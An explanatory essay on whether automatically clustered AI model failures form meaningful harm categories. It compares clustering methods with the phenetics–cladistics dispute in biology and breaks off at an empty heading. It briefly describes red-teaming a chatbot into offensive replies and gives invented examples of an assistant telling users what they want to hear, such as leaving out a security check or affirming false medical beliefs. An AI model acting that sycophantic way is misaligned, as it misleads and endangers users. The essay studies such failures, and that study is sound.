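# Do Automatically Clustered Model Failures Form Meaningful Harm Categories?

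## How failures are clustered, and the claim to be tested

In failure clustering, evaluators collect failures, which are cases where an AI model gave a wrong answer or took an unwanted action, and an algorithm groups the similar ones. The evaluators then interpret each group as a kind of misbehavior. A failure mode is a way of failing that many failures supposedly share, such as agreeing with whatever the user already believes. A harm category groups failures by the harm they cause or could cause, who is harmed, and how badly.

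The clustering algorithm produces only groups of similar records. Calling one of these groups a failure mode or a harm category requires further assumptions, which people who use the method often leave unstated.

### Why evaluators cluster

Evaluators cluster failures automatically mainly because there is too much to read. In its 2026 alignment assessment of four cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a search through roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. A person who spent one minute on each flagged transcript would need about 77 working years. Anthropic knew what it was looking for, but evaluators often don't, and a search is of little use for finding a kind of failure that nobody has thought of yet. Clustering is attractive because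 it needs no list of categories in advance. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) makes this case for robots and self-driving cars, where experts still sift many of the logs by hand.

Saban (2026) argues in *FailureScope* that an average benchmark score gives a practitioner almost no information about which capabilities a model lacks. Two models can both score 80 percent but fail on entirely different questions.

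In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), researchers had one language model write half a million questions for a chatbot called Dialogue-Prompted Gopher. A smaller model, trained to recognize offensive language, marked the replies to 18,444 of them (3.7 percent) as offensive. To understand why the chatbot failed, the researchers sorted those questions into 100 groups by wording and read through the groups. One group contained questions about what the chatbot would do if it were invisible or had a day without rules. They concluded that the clusters "reveal specific failure modes", in this case going along with a dubious premise, and suggested adding training examples in which a speaker rejects the premise.

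The algorithm had only the questions, not the replies, and it returned 100 groups because the researchers asked for 100. "Goes along with the premise" is people's interpretation of a group of questions about getting away with things, though it may well be right.

### From a log to a set of points

Newer pipelines have the same structure with more stages. The first stage, collecting failures, already requires a judgment about what counts as a failure. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses only test questions with a checkable answer. When no such answer exists, evaluators usually ask another language model to judge, and that model can be wrong. For one class of attacks on AI agents, Saban found that the success rate reported by a judging model differed by 73 to 100 percentage points from the rate observed when the attacks were actually run. Clusters built from verdicts like these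 may group the judge's mistakes instead of real failures.

Many teams next have a language model describe what went wrong in each case, because the raw text mostly reflects the subject matter. Huang and colleagues warn that groups built from the prompts alone tend to follow topic, so they have a model (GPT-5.2) compare each wrong answer with the right one, write down the error, and attach that note to the question. Gupta and colleagues have a model that can read images explain each robot failure, then group the explanations without the raw record.

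Such an explanation is a guess at the cause of a failure. Gupta and colleagues used a model to compare these guesses with experts' explanations of failures by kitchen robots, and it judged that the two agreed in 76 percent of simulated cases and 57 percent of real ones. Grouping the explanations afterwards does not correct the bad ones.

An algorithm needs numbers to compare failures. The form in which it receives a failure is called the failure's representation. The most common representation is an embedding, a list of numbers that a trained model computes from a text so that texts used in similar ways get similar numbers. *Monitoring LLM Safety with BERTopic* (Prakash, 2026), a how-to guide on the IEEE Computer Society's website, recommends models that produce 384 to 768 numbers per text. Treating these numbers as coordinates makes each failure a point in a space with that many dimensions,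 where similar failures are closer together.

Failures can also be clustered by which models fail, rather than by text alone. Saban represents each test task as a row of passes and fails, one for each of 18 models, and adds a text embedding at low weight. Two tasks are then close together when the same models fail on both, even if the tasks cover different subjects. Most of the resulting clusters mix benchmarks, with exam questions grouped with programming exercises.

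Distances between points tend to become inflated in spaces with hundreds of dimensions, as scikit-learn's *Clustering* documentation notes. Many pipelines therefore compress the points first, often with UMAP, a method that reduces the number of dimensions while keeping near neighbors close together. Prakash suggests reducing to two or five dimensions, and Saban uses thirty. Clustering is possible without this step, although Prakash writes that it is not. *Systematic Diagnosis of Brittle Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) embedded every sentence of a model's written reasoning and clustered the full-length embeddings directly.

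### k-means and HDBSCAN

Clustering groups items by similarity, without predefined labels. Most clustering of model failures uses one of two algorithms, which differ in how they handle a failure that doesn't fit any cluster.

For k-means, the user first picks the number of groups, k. The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

1. It chooses k starting positions, called centroids, for example by picking k of the failures at random.
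2. It assigns every failure to the nearest centroid.
3. It moves each centroid to the average position of the failures assigned to it, and returns to step 2 until the centroids stop moving.

The procedure is a search for centroids that make the following sum small, where $x_i$ is the position of failure $i$ and $\mu_j$ is the position of centroid $j$:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{j} \lVert x_i - \mu_j \rVert^2$$

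It always stops, but not always at the smallest possible sum. Different starting positions can produce different groups, so users commonly run it several times.

K-means partitions the data, dividing all the items into groups that do not overlap. Every failure is assigned to a group, however unusual it is. McInnes and Healy (2017), in *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering*, object to calling this clustering. They reserve the word for finding subsets that naturally belong together, without requiring every point to be placed in one. If the data hold no clear clusters, they write, "partitioning will simply return a poor solution", and they want an algorithm whose output gives some indication of that.

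HDBSCAN, which Campello, Moulavi and Sander developed, can leave points out. *How HDBSCAN Works*, the guide that accompanies the hdbscan software, compares clusters to islands of dense points in a sparse sea. The steps are these:

1. For each point, the algorithm measures the distance to, say, its fifth-nearest neighbor. This "core distance" is short in a crowd and long in isolation.
2. It replaces the distance between any two points $a$ and $b$ with the largest of three numbers, $\max\{\mathrm{core}(a), \mathrm{core}(b), d(a,b)\}$. Points in a crowd stay where they were relative to each other, and isolated points move further off.
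3. It links all the points into one network and then cuts the links, longest first, so that the network falls apart into smaller and smaller pieces.
4. It disregards small breaks. If a piece that comes away has fewer members than a minimum the user has set, those points have merely dropped out, and the rest carries on as the same cluster. Only a break into two pieces of sufficient size counts as a split.
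5. It keeps the clusters that survive over the longest range of cuts, and never keeps both a cluster and a part of it. Any point outside the chosen clusters gets the label −1, for noise.

(The guide calls the survival score in the last step "stability". That is a narrower thing than the clusters staying the same when someone changes the data or the settings, which is what stability means in the rest of the discussion.)

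The user no longer has to choose the number of clusters, but still sets the minimum cluster size and the number of neighbors. Prakash warns that small changes to settings like these can alter the clusters dramatically.

A large share of failures can end up as noise. Huang and colleagues report noise rates between 32 and 51 percent for five models tested with their own method, and 61 and 77 percent for failures collected with two earlier methods. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the five, has eleven clusters and a noise rate of 50.5 percent, so about half of its failures fall under no failure mode. The rate also depends on the information used for clustering. On the same 1,253 tasks, Saban's pipeline discarded 45.2 percent as noise when it used text alone and 3.0 percent when it used mostly pass/fail results.

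"Noise" is an unfortunate word for failures that fit no cluster, at least in safety work. A failure can be left out because its record is garbled, or because it has happened only once so far. Gupta and colleagues also set aside cases that match no group, and note that these may be rare or previously unseen failures.

### Naming the groups

The clustering algorithm outputs each cluster as a number and a list of members. A language model now usually describes what the members have in common. Saban's pipeline shows the model the five members nearest the center. Huang and colleagues are more careful. They show it a few central failures and some from the edge of the cluster, each paired with the most similar question that the tested model answered correctly. The pairs are meant to keep the naming model from describing the cluster too broadly, by showing it where the failures stop.

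A good cluster can still get a bad name. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), researchers clustered descriptions of failures from tasks in which pairs of AI agents had to pool what each could see. They barred the model that named the clusters from using nine generic words, including "verify", "communicate" and "format", because it would otherwise have given quite different problems the same uninformative label. They then read the 16 named clusters and sorted them into four stages of conversation from an older theory of how people reach common ground, so the final categories depend a good deal on that theory.

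In Saban's dialogue data, one cluster of 162 tasks is labeled "deep-context collapse". All five models failed practically every one of those tasks, so the rows of passes and fails are nearly identical and record only that the models failed. Most of the tasks come from deep in a conversation, which makes the label reasonable, but the cause it adds is still a hypothesis.

Some researchers group failures without measuring distances between them. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) compares clustering with giving a language model all the questions that another model got wrong and asking what they have in common. Gupta and colleagues also have a language model sort the explanations several times under differently worded instructions and then reconcile the results. The question of what the groups mean applies to these methods too.

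### Eight invented failures

Suppose an evaluator has eight failures of one assistant and knows their causes, which never happens in practice. In four, the model lacks the relevant knowledge. In the other four, it has the knowledge and answers correctly when a neutral user asks, but tells the user in the failed case what they want to hear.

| Failure | What the model did | Topic | Form | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
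| A | Gave a maximum dose for a rare drug that is twice the true one | medicine | false claim | does not know |
| B | Agreed with a user who was sure that antibiotics cure colds | medicine | false claim | pleases the user |
| C | Explained how to stop taking a rare drug, but left out lowering the dose gradually | medicine | missing step | does not know |
| D | Left the blood test out of a treatment plan for a user who hates needles | medicine | missing step | pleases the user |
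| E | Misstated what an obscure programming function returns | code | false claim | does not know |
| F | Assured a proud user that a faulty program had no bugs | code | false claim | pleases the user |
| G | Gave upgrade instructions for an obscure database without a necessary conversion | code | missing step | does not know |
| H | Wrote an upload page without a security check, for a user who calls such checks a waste of time | code | missing step | pleases the user |

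Each attribute cuts the eight in half, and no two of the cuts agree:

| Sorted by | One half | Other half |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | A, B, C, D (medicine) | E, F, G, H (code) |
| Form | A, B, E, F (false claim) | C, D, G, H (missing step) |
| Cause | A, C, E, G (does not know) | B, D, F, H (pleases the user) |

Sorting by topic puts twelve pairs of failures together, but only four of those pairs share a cause. An evaluator can't tell why a failure happened from knowing only that it is about medicine.

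All three partitions are correct, and each is useful to somebody. A hospital considering the assistant wants the medical failures grouped together. A developer who wants to repair it needs them grouped by cause, because supplying the missing facts would help with A, C, E and G but not the other four. The clustering algorithm has no information about these purposes. K-means with k set to 2 would probably return the split by topic if run on embeddings of the prompts, and might return the split by form if run on descriptions of the errors. HDBSCAN with a minimum cluster size of ten, the setting that both Saban and Prakash use, would label all eight as noise.

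### The inference in five premises

The claim to be tested is that a cluster of failures is a meaningful category of harm. Some uses of clusters don't require a claim this strong. An evaluator who uses them only to decide which logs to open first, for example, loses little if the groups are arbitrary. The stronger claim rests on five premises, and "meaningful" means something different in each.

1. *The representation captures the likeness that matters.* Here a meaningful grouping is one in which distance tracks the thing the evaluator cares about. For the developer looking for causes, A ought to lie closer to G than to B, although A and B are both false statements about medicine. Likeness that anyone can read off the output, such as topic, wording or format, is surface similarity, and the premise fails for this developer if the representation holds nothing else.

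2. *The data contain groups.* The failures must bunch together with thinner regions in between, before any algorithm draws a line. k-means will cut an even cloud of points into four parts as readily as it will find four real clumps. Saban chose settings by the silhouette, a score for how much closer items lie to their own cluster than to the next one, and scores of that kind are part of the evidence on this premise.

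3. *The groups are stable.* Stability is how far the clusters stay the same when the data, the settings or the representation change. A group that disappears when the evaluator adds a week of logs, or restarts the program from another random position, describes the run more than the model. Stability alone is cheap, however. The split of the eight failures by topic could come back on every run and still mix both causes in each half.

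4. *The members share a mechanism.* A mechanism is whatever produces the failure: a condition in the task, a state inside the model, or an effect of training. Huang and colleagues build this into their definition of a failure mode, whose members must share "a common error mechanism or underlying cause". In practice they look for a coherent region in the space of embeddings, and they concede that such a region may mix several mechanisms or reflect a spurious correlation. The definition asks for a cause and the procedure finds a neighborhood. To close the gap one would have to intervene. If removing the user's stated opinion from the prompt repairs B, D, F and H and leaves the other four as they were, those four belong together in a sense that no distance can establish.

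5. *The groups line up with harm.* The members must do or threaten similar damage, to similar people, at a similar level of severity. This does not follow from a shared mechanism, and it does not strictly require one, since a leak of medical records is a privacy harm whatever caused it. Among the eight, A could poison a patient and H could let an intruder into a company's servers. Both are grave, and they have neither topic, form nor cause in common. B shares its topic and form with A and would usually do far less damage.

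Validity is how far the evidence supports the meaning people read into the clusters, and it is most in question for the premises about mechanism and harm. Prakash's guide goes from clusters to harm in one step. Prakash tells readers to map each cluster to a risk category such as "Privacy & PII Exposure" (PII is personally identifiable information), and says that if the cluster grows suddenly, "you know there was a spike in privacy leaks". But the guide's own rule for that category includes clusters that "discuss or disclose" personal data, so the spike would count both a user asking how to protect an address and a model giving away someone's address. Similarly, a third of the 500 conversations in the worked example are benign by design, yet the guide describes every cluster as a bucket of related failure modes. Prakash does recommend checking the clusters against expert labels and across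 repeated runs, which might well catch the error.

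## Classifying by overall similarity or by descent: the dispute in biology

From the late 1950s into the 1980s, two schools of biologists argued over whether similar organisms belong in the same group. Pheneticists grouped organisms by overall similarity, using every feature they could record, while cladists grouped them by common descent.

The methods used to cluster failures come partly from this dispute. In 1963 the pheneticists Robert Sokal and Peter Sneath published *Principles of Numerical Taxonomy*, which Aldenderfer and Blashfield (1984) credit as the major stimulus for clustering methods in general. Every organism has ancestors, so biologists can ask whether a grouping matches a real history. The comparison with model failures is limited because it isn't obvious what would correspond to descent for them.

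When the argument began, classification was mostly the work of specialists who each knew one kind of organism well. The leading theorists, Ernst Mayr and George Gaylord Simpson, wanted classifications to reflect evolution but gave no fixed procedure for producing them. Simpson listed eight steps, from selecting specimens to naming the groups, and added that taxonomists go through them with a good deal of "overlapping, jumping, and backtracking". Almost all of the expert's practical knowledge went into the backtracking, as Sterner (2014) points out in *Well-Structured Biology*, and outsiders had no way to check it.

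### A bet about bees

Sokal was an outsider of this kind, a statistically minded biologist in the insect department of the University of Kansas. According to a memoir from the National Academy of Sciences (2024), he rashly suggested at a lunchtime seminar that statistics could classify insects more reliably than an authority who declares some features more important than others. His colleagues strongly disagreed, and Charles Michener, an eminent bee specialist, agreed to a test.

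Michener supplied a table of 122 characters for 98 species of bee. (A character is any feature that varies between organisms, such as wing length.) Sokal had to invent a method and carry it out on mechanical calculators. Sterner reports that the result slightly improved on Michener's own classification. Michener accepted it and became a co-author. It took the two a couple of years to notice that the procedure had made no use of evolution. The test is weaker evidence than it sounds because Michener himself helped evaluate the outcome and nobody knew the bees' true evolutionary history.

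Sneath reached the same idea from medicine. He was studying *Chromobacterium*, a bacterium of soil and water that occasionally infects people, and had sorted 38 strains into two broad groups. When he read up on the theory to decide whether these were two species, he found very little logic in how people made such decisions. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Sneath (1986) recalls that the persistent problem was how much weight to give each character. He concluded that all characters should count equally, because a character only seems important when many others are correlated with it.

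Feathers, for example, look like an important character because animals with feathers also share wings, beaks and many other traits. If those traits are already in the table, they will group the birds on their own, and giving feathers extra weight would count the same evidence twice.

### The phenetic method

Sokal and Sneath turned this into a procedure that anyone could follow for any organism:

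1. The taxonomist chooses the organisms and records as many characters as possible, leaving out only those that follow logically from others.
2. The characters go into a table, with one row for each organism and one column for each character.
3. The taxonomist computes a similarity for every pair of organisms, with every character counting the same. In the simplest version, similarity is the proportion of characters on which the two agree, and distance is 1 minus that proportion.
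4. The two organisms with the shortest distance form the first cluster.
5. The taxonomist works out how far this cluster is from everything else, joins the next closest pair, and carries on until all the organisms hang together in one tree.

Step 5 needs a rule for the distance between clusters. Under average linkage, a common choice, it is the average over all pairs with one member in each cluster:

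$$d(A,B)=\frac{1}{|A|\,|B|}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{b\in B} d(a,b)$$

Taxonomists get the groups by cutting the finished tree at some height. Sterner stresses that each stage uses only the output of the previous one. Unlike Simpson's experts, a taxonomist who dislikes the tree can't go back and adjust a few characters, but has to start again with different specimens, characters or algorithms.

The main attraction was that other people could repeat the work. According to the biology website Frozen Evolution, different taxonomists who process the same organisms do in practice arrive at more or less the same groups, provided they use enough characters and the same clustering method.

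Pheneticists also wanted to avoid speculating about ancestors. Arthur Cain, one of the school's founders, had worked on land snails with few fossils to go on, and he objected to evolutionary classifications that rested on poor data. The purest pheneticists went further and held, according to *Hennigian Phylogenetics*, that evolutionary history is unknowable and so can't be the basis of a classification.

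Their remaining argument was that classifying by overall similarity is useful. If the members of a group share a hundred characters, a doctor, farmer or museum curator who identifies a new specimen as a member can predict a great deal about it. A classification based on a single character may be useful only to the person who chose that character.

### Lizard, crocodile and bird

A small table shows how the two schools part company. It covers three animals, plus a salamander for later use.

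| Character | Salamander | Lizard | Crocodile | Bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amnion (a membrane around the embryo) | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Fully divided ventricle (the heart's main pumping chamber) | no | no | yes | yes |
| Muscular gizzard that grinds food | no | no | yes | yes |
| Feathers | no | no | no | yes |
| Wings | no | no | no | yes |
| Toothless beak | no | no | no | yes |
| Short, fused tail | no | no | no | yes |
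| Constant high body temperature | no | no | no | yes |

The lizard and the crocodile match on six of the eight characters, the crocodile and the bird on three, and the lizard and the bird on one. The distances are therefore 0.25, 0.625 and 0.875. Average linkage first joins the lizard and the crocodile, at 0.25. It then adds the bird at the average of its distances to the other two, (0.625 + 0.875) / 2 = 0.75. The tree matches the traditional classification, in which lizards and crocodiles are reptiles and birds are a separate group.

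The German entomologist Willi Hennig would have read the same table differently. He set out his method in a 1950 book, which became influential mainly after it was translated into English in 1966. Hennig saw that a similarity score combines two kinds of likeness. Species may be alike because they have kept a feature from a remote ancestor, or because they inherited a feature that first appeared in a more recent one. Only the more recent features, called derived characters, are evidence that two species are more closely related to each other than to a third.

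A cladist can find out which state of a character is derived by looking at an animal from outside the group, in this case the salamander. It has no feathers, wings, beak, fused tail or constant high temperature, so the lack of them is probably the original condition. The lizard and the crocodile agree on all five characters only because neither has changed. Grouping them for that reason would equally justify grouping the crocodile with the salamander.

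That leaves three characters with a shared derived state. The amnion separates the lizard, crocodile and bird from the salamander, but it can't show which two of them are closest because all three have it. Whether a state is derived depends on which animals one compares. The amnion is new when one compares lizards with salamanders, but lizards and birds both inherited it from an older ancestor. The other two characters, the divided ventricle and the gizzard, both group the crocodile with the bird.

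A cladist can also apply the parsimony rule, which is to count the changes each possible tree requires and prefer the tree with the fewest. If the crocodile and the bird are closest relatives, every character in the table needs to change only once, for a total of 8. Each of the other two trees requires 10, because the ventricle and the gizzard must each have arisen twice, or arisen once and then disappeared in one line. DNA comparisons, which don't depend on a choice of anatomical features, also indicate that crocodiles are the closest living relatives of birds.

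Hennig's school then held that only clades, groups containing an ancestor and all of its descendants, should be named. A group that contains an ancestor but leaves out some of its descendants is paraphyletic. The everyday group "reptiles" is paraphyletic because it excludes birds, which also descend from the common ancestor of lizards and crocodiles. Cladists had to either count birds as reptiles or give up the name. In the textbook *Cladistics* (2020), Williams and Ebach trace the whole conflict to harmless-sounding phrases like "birds evolved from reptiles" and to the clash between people who wanted to keep paraphyletic groups and people who didn't.

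The camps overlapped, since Sokal, a founder of phenetics, also helped to build the cladists' main tool. The National Academy of Sciences memoir notes that he and his Kansas colleague Joseph Camin developed the first numerical method and software for estimating an evolutionary tree by a form of parsimony.

### The tree depends on choices

Critics of phenetics doubted that its results were as objective as its arithmetic, and the table above shows why. Feathers, wings and the short tail all relate to flight, and a biologist might reasonably object to counting flight three times. Without those three characters, the crocodile agrees with the lizard on three of the remaining five and with the bird on three, so it is equally similar to both.

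The formula for similarity matters as much. John Gower's coefficient, from *A General Coefficient of Similarity*, averages over only those characters that allow a comparison:

$$s_{ij}=\frac{\sum_k s_{ijk}}{\sum_k \delta_{ijk}}$$

For a yes-or-no character $k$, the score $s_{ijk}$ is 1 if organisms $i$ and $j$ both have the feature and 0 otherwise. The term $\delta_{ijk}$ is 1 if the two can be compared on that character and 0 if they can't, and they can't be compared on a feature that both lack. Shared absences are excluded because even very different organisms have many of them. Lizards and crocodiles, for example, both lack trunks and antlers.

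Under this formula, the lizard and the crocodile share one of three characters, which gives 1/3. The crocodile and the bird share three of eight, which gives 3/8, so the crocodile is now grouped with the bird. If the biologist had written "teeth" in the table instead of "toothless beak", the facts would be the same, but the lizard and the crocodile would share two of four characters, and the crocodile would be grouped with the lizard again.

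Pheneticists replied that eight characters are far too few. In Sokal and Sneath's theory, the characters studied are a sample from a much larger population of traits, which the genome ultimately contains. The classification should stabilize as the sample grows, like the result of an opinion poll. This reasoning explains why Michener's table had 122 columns. But it works only if there is a definite population of traits to sample from. A researcher can record a wing as one character or as thirty, and the ugly duckling theorem shows that any two things would be equally similar if every conceivable property counted equally.

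They also answered that a pheneticist's choices are at least written down, so a critic can change one and rerun the analysis. Nobody could do that with an expert's intuitive judgment of bees. The answer is fair, but it doesn't help anyone decide which of several published trees to believe. Frozen Evolution grants that the results are repeatable but still describes the choice of a clustering method as an unsolved problem. The memoir adds that arbitrary definitions of characters troubled every school at the time, including the cladists, because nearly all the data were anatomical.

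### Convergence and uneven change

Even a perfect measure of similarity could give the wrong evolutionary history. One reason is convergence, in which lineages evolve the same feature independently. Mammals and birds both have a constant high body temperature and a fully divided ventricle, but their common ancestor had neither. Including these features in a similarity score makes mammals and birds look somewhat more closely related than they are.

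Pheneticists expected that comparing more characters would reduce this problem. Mammals and birds converged on a few features but diverged in thousands of others, so in a large table the convergent features should have little effect on overall similarity.

A bigger sample does not solve the problem of lineages that change at different speeds. Average linkage gives the right history if all lineages change at roughly the same pace, because then the two species with the fewest differences are also the two that separated most recently. In the table, five characters changed in the bird's line after it split from the crocodile's, and none changed in the crocodile's. The crocodile resembles the lizard because neither has changed much. If birds have changed faster in most of their anatomy, a bigger sample will only give a more exact measure of the difference in speed.

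A large test of this came in 1990, when Charles Sibley, Jon Ahlquist and Burt Monroe classified birds by how firmly DNA strands from pairs of species bind together. This measure reflects the similarity of whole genomes, so nobody could object that it used too few characters or biased ones. Some of their groups have held up, including the one that unites chickens and ducks, but others have not. They divided the songbirds into two groups, one of which, the "Corvida", turned out to be a collection of old lineages about as distant from each other as from the remaining songbirds. These lineages had looked like a group because they had all kept features of the earliest songbirds.

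Many pheneticists responded to both problems by saying that they had never claimed to trace descent. According to the memoir, most studies sorted species into nested groups without claiming that these corresponded to units of evolutionary history. On that view, the Corvida are a good set of similar birds. The position is consistent, but anyone who wants to know where a feature came from, or in what order features arose, needs groups that follow descent.

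### Ancestry has to be inferred too

Pheneticists fairly asked the cladists in return how anyone knows the lines of descent. Haber (2008), in *Phylogenetic Inference*, writes that the history of life is not directly observable, and that biologists have to infer it from data that are incomplete at best. The philosopher of biology Joseph Henry Woodger had made this complaint in 1945, calling common descent "something assumed, not observed".

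The difficulty is greatest with homology, which is similarity that two species inherited from a common ancestor. The arm bones of a bat and a bird are homologous because both animals inherited a forelimb with those bones, but their wings are not, because each lineage evolved the forelimb into a wing separately. Cladists need to know which similarities are homologies before they build an evolutionary tree, but they usually identify homologies by looking at the tree.

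Hennig knew about this circle and was not much troubled by it. In the method he called "reciprocal illumination", the biologist draws up a tree from some of the evidence, checks it against other evidence, such as where the species live, and then reconsiders both. Sterner reports that Hennig answered the charge of circular reasoning by quoting someone else's remark that it "applies logically, but not to practical investigation".

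A better defense rests on Hennig's proposal that a cladist should start by treating every shared derived character as evidence of relationship, and call it convergence only when the other evidence outweighs it. Body temperature and the divided ventricle, taken alone, would join mammals with birds. But many more characters join birds with crocodiles, and these could have supported other groupings instead. When characters that have no obvious connection with each other all support one tree, coincidence is a poor explanation. The method can still fail, for instance when two lineages adapt to the same way of life and converge on many features at once.

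Biologists can also test their methods on an invented history, where they know the true tree. Camin drew a set of imaginary animals, the Caminalcules, that evolve from one another. Scientific American's *Synthetic Classification* explains that the set has 29 living species and 48 fossil ones, and that it comes with the true tree. Sokal used the animals to develop his numerical methods. A method that fails on them has a serious problem, but success shows only that it works on evolution as Camin imagined it, which may be easier to reconstruct than real evolution.

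### Useful groups and tangled histories

Strict cladistics rejects many groups that people find useful. Fish are paraphyletic because the group excludes land vertebrates, which descend from fish. So are monkeys without the apes, and wasps without the ants and bees. Whales descend from even-toed hoofed animals, the group that includes cows, pigs and hippopotamuses, but someone who studies grazing has little reason to include whales. Microbiologists still group cells without a nucleus as prokaryotes, although cells with a nucleus evolved from them.

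Evolutionary taxonomists like Mayr thought that a general classification should record both descent and how far a lineage has changed. On this view, birds deserve their own class because they have changed so much. Cladists answered that judging how much a lineage has changed is a matter of taste, and that leaving birds out of "reptiles" obscures their descent from that group. Ecologists can still group animals as grazers or swimmers, as long as nobody treats these groups as branches of the evolutionary tree.

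The rule also causes problems when applied to individual species. A new species often splits off from one population of an older species, and the older species survives but becomes paraphyletic. By some estimates, up to 20 percent of animal species and between 20 and 50 percent of plant species are paraphyletic. Many cladists reply that the rule was meant only for groups of species.

Bacteria are harder to classify by descent because they pass genes to neighbors that are not their offspring. Haber and Velasco (2022), in *Notes to Phylogenetic Inference*, point out that such transfers produce histories shaped like nets. One gene in a bacterium may have come from its parent cells and another from a distant species, so the two genes have different trees. Biologists can still work out each gene's history by cladistic methods, but how they group the organisms by descent depends on which genes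 they follow. Plants that hybridize pose a similar problem, and some botanists consider phenetic methods less likely to misclassify them.

### Pattern cladistics

In the late 1970s some cladists, including Norman Platnick and Colin Patterson, came to agree with part of the pheneticists' complaint. These pattern cladists argued that a classification should not assume anything about evolution in advance. Platnick wrote in 1979 that if a classification is to test theories about how evolution works, its construction "must be independent of any particular theory of process". Ronald Brady argued that common descent explains why living things fall into groups within groups, so a biologist who defines the groups by descent assumes the explanation when describing what it should explain.

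The pattern cladists still differed from the pheneticists, who counted overall similarity, because they kept Hennig's restriction to characters that mark out a group within a larger group. In the table, the amnion marks out lizard, crocodile and bird, and inside that group the divided ventricle marks out crocodile and bird. The lack of feathers does not mark out a group, because it is also found throughout the rest of the animal kingdom. The pattern cladists held that one can see this nesting in the characters first and then conclude that descent produced it.

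Opponents of pattern cladistics doubted that anyone can observe characters without some theory about what counts as the same feature in two animals. Pattern cladists have said they never wanted to exclude all theory, only the theory that the classification is supposed to support. They also accept common ancestry as the explanation for the groups. They are few today, perhaps because most biologists are so sure of common descent that they see no need to keep it out of classification. Their warning matters more in a field where nobody is yet sure what process produced the groups.

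### What each side won

Cladists won the argument about the purpose of biological classification. Taxonomists have spent the past fifty years removing paraphyletic groups from the formal system, and cladistics is now the usual way to classify organisms. But many biologists have replaced its original technique, parsimony, with statistical models of how characters or DNA sequences change, although committed cladists object that nobody has shown these models to be more accurate on real data.

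Pheneticists won much of the argument about working methods. Today both cladists and their rivals start from a table of organisms' traits and analyze it by computer. Sterner sees numerical taxonomy's legacy as a division of labor between people who study methods of classification and people who know the organisms.

Similarity also still works better than descent for some tasks. Taxonomists use phenetic methods to separate closely related species, and ecologists have adopted them to compare communities of plants and animals. Sneath became interested in identifying microbes, where by 1986 computer techniques were becoming normal in diagnostic instruments. Hospital laboratory staff need to match an unknown bacterium to a described species, which they can do without tracing its ancestry.

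Distance methods even survive in the study of descent, mainly because they are fast. Ten species can be arranged in more than 34 million different branching trees, and checking all the possible trees soon becomes hopeless as species are added. Neighbor-joining avoids the search by building one tree step by step from a table of distances. Unlike average linkage, it allows for lineages that change at different speeds. With four species, its rule amounts to dividing them into two pairs so that the differences within the pairs add up to as little as possible. For the animals in the table, counting the characters on which they differ, the choices are these:

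| Division into pairs | Differences within the pairs | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Salamander with lizard, crocodile with bird | 1 + 5 | 6 |
| Salamander with crocodile, lizard with bird | 3 + 7 | 10 |
| Salamander with bird, lizard with crocodile | 8 + 2 | 10 |

Neighbor-joining puts the crocodile with the bird, using all eight characters with equal weight and no information about which are derived. Average linkage, applied to the same four animals, would first join the lizard with the salamander, because they differ in only one character. So overall difference can carry information about descent, provided the method doesn't assume that the least different animals are the closest relatives. But the calculation doesn't show where the tree begins, so to read the tree as a history, a biologist has to know from other evidence that the salamander's line branched off first.

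## What makes two failures similar

In 1969 the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that if every property anyone could define counts equally, any two different things are exactly as similar as any other two. He called this the theorem of the ugly duckling, after Hans Christian Andersen's story, because it makes a duckling as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other. The pheneticists expected a long enough list of characters to settle how similar two organisms are, but the longest possible list would make every pair equally similar.

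An evaluator who groups failures by similarity has already decided which features count, perhaps through the choice of an embedding model or the wording of a prompt. This decision largely determines which failures are grouped together.

### The ugly duckling theorem

The proof only requires counting. Take three of the eight invented failures: A (the wrong maximum dose), B (agreeing that antibiotics cure colds) and G (the upgrade instructions without a necessary conversion). A predicate is anything that can be true or false of a thing. Two predicates that are true of exactly the same failures count as one here, so a predicate amounts to an answer of true or false for each failure. Three failures allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 predicates:

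| True of | Example |
|---|---|
| none | is about cooking |
| A | is about a dose |
| B | mentions antibiotics |
| G | is about code |
| A and B | is about medicine |
| A and G | happened because the model lacked knowledge |
| B and G | is about medicine exactly when the model was pleasing the user |
| A, B and G | is a failure |

Exactly two of the eight predicates, "is about medicine" and "is a failure", are true of both A and B. A and G also share exactly two, and so do B and G.

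The argument works for any number of things $n$. A predicate that is true of both members of a pair can still be either true or false of each of the other $n-2$ things, so the pair shares

$$2^{n-2}$$

predicates, whichever pair it is. With all eight failures, each pair shares 64 of 256. Counting shared absences doesn't help, because every pair also has $2^{n-2}$ predicates that are false of both.

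The predicate for B and G looks contrived, so a reader may want to remove it from the list. B and G would then share one predicate, while the other pairs would still share two. Removing it is a way of choosing features, which the theorem shows is unavoidable.

Blumson points out in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* that the conclusion is absurd if taken as a fact about ducks, and lists the possible ways to avoid it. One is to question what the theorem assumes about infinity. Another is to hold that real properties are sparse, so that most predicates, including the contrived one, don't correspond to any property. The third is to deny that resemblance depends on the number of properties two things share. The first is little help to an evaluator, whose log is finite. Treating properties as sparse or weighting them unequally requires someone to say which features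 matter.

*Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (2025) proposes weighting predicates by simplicity. A predicate gets more weight if a shorter computer program can generate the things it is true of. "Is about medicine" would then outweigh the contrived predicate, which needs both a topic and a cause. However, the length of a program depends on the programming language, and in a language with a single word for the contrived predicate, its program would be short. Simplicity also gives no reason to group the eight failures by topic rather than by form or cause, since all three are about equally easy to state.

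According to the survey *Semantic Measures for the Comparison of Units of Language, Concepts or Instances* (2013), cognitive science resolves the philosophical worry about similarity because people compare only partial mental representations of objects, never the objects themselves. A clustering algorithm likewise compares lists of a few hundred numbers that represent the failures, so properties those numbers don't encode, such as the day of the week a failure happened, can't affect the comparison. Similarity is well defined within a fixed representation, but the evaluator still has to choose the representation.

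### Features that support prediction

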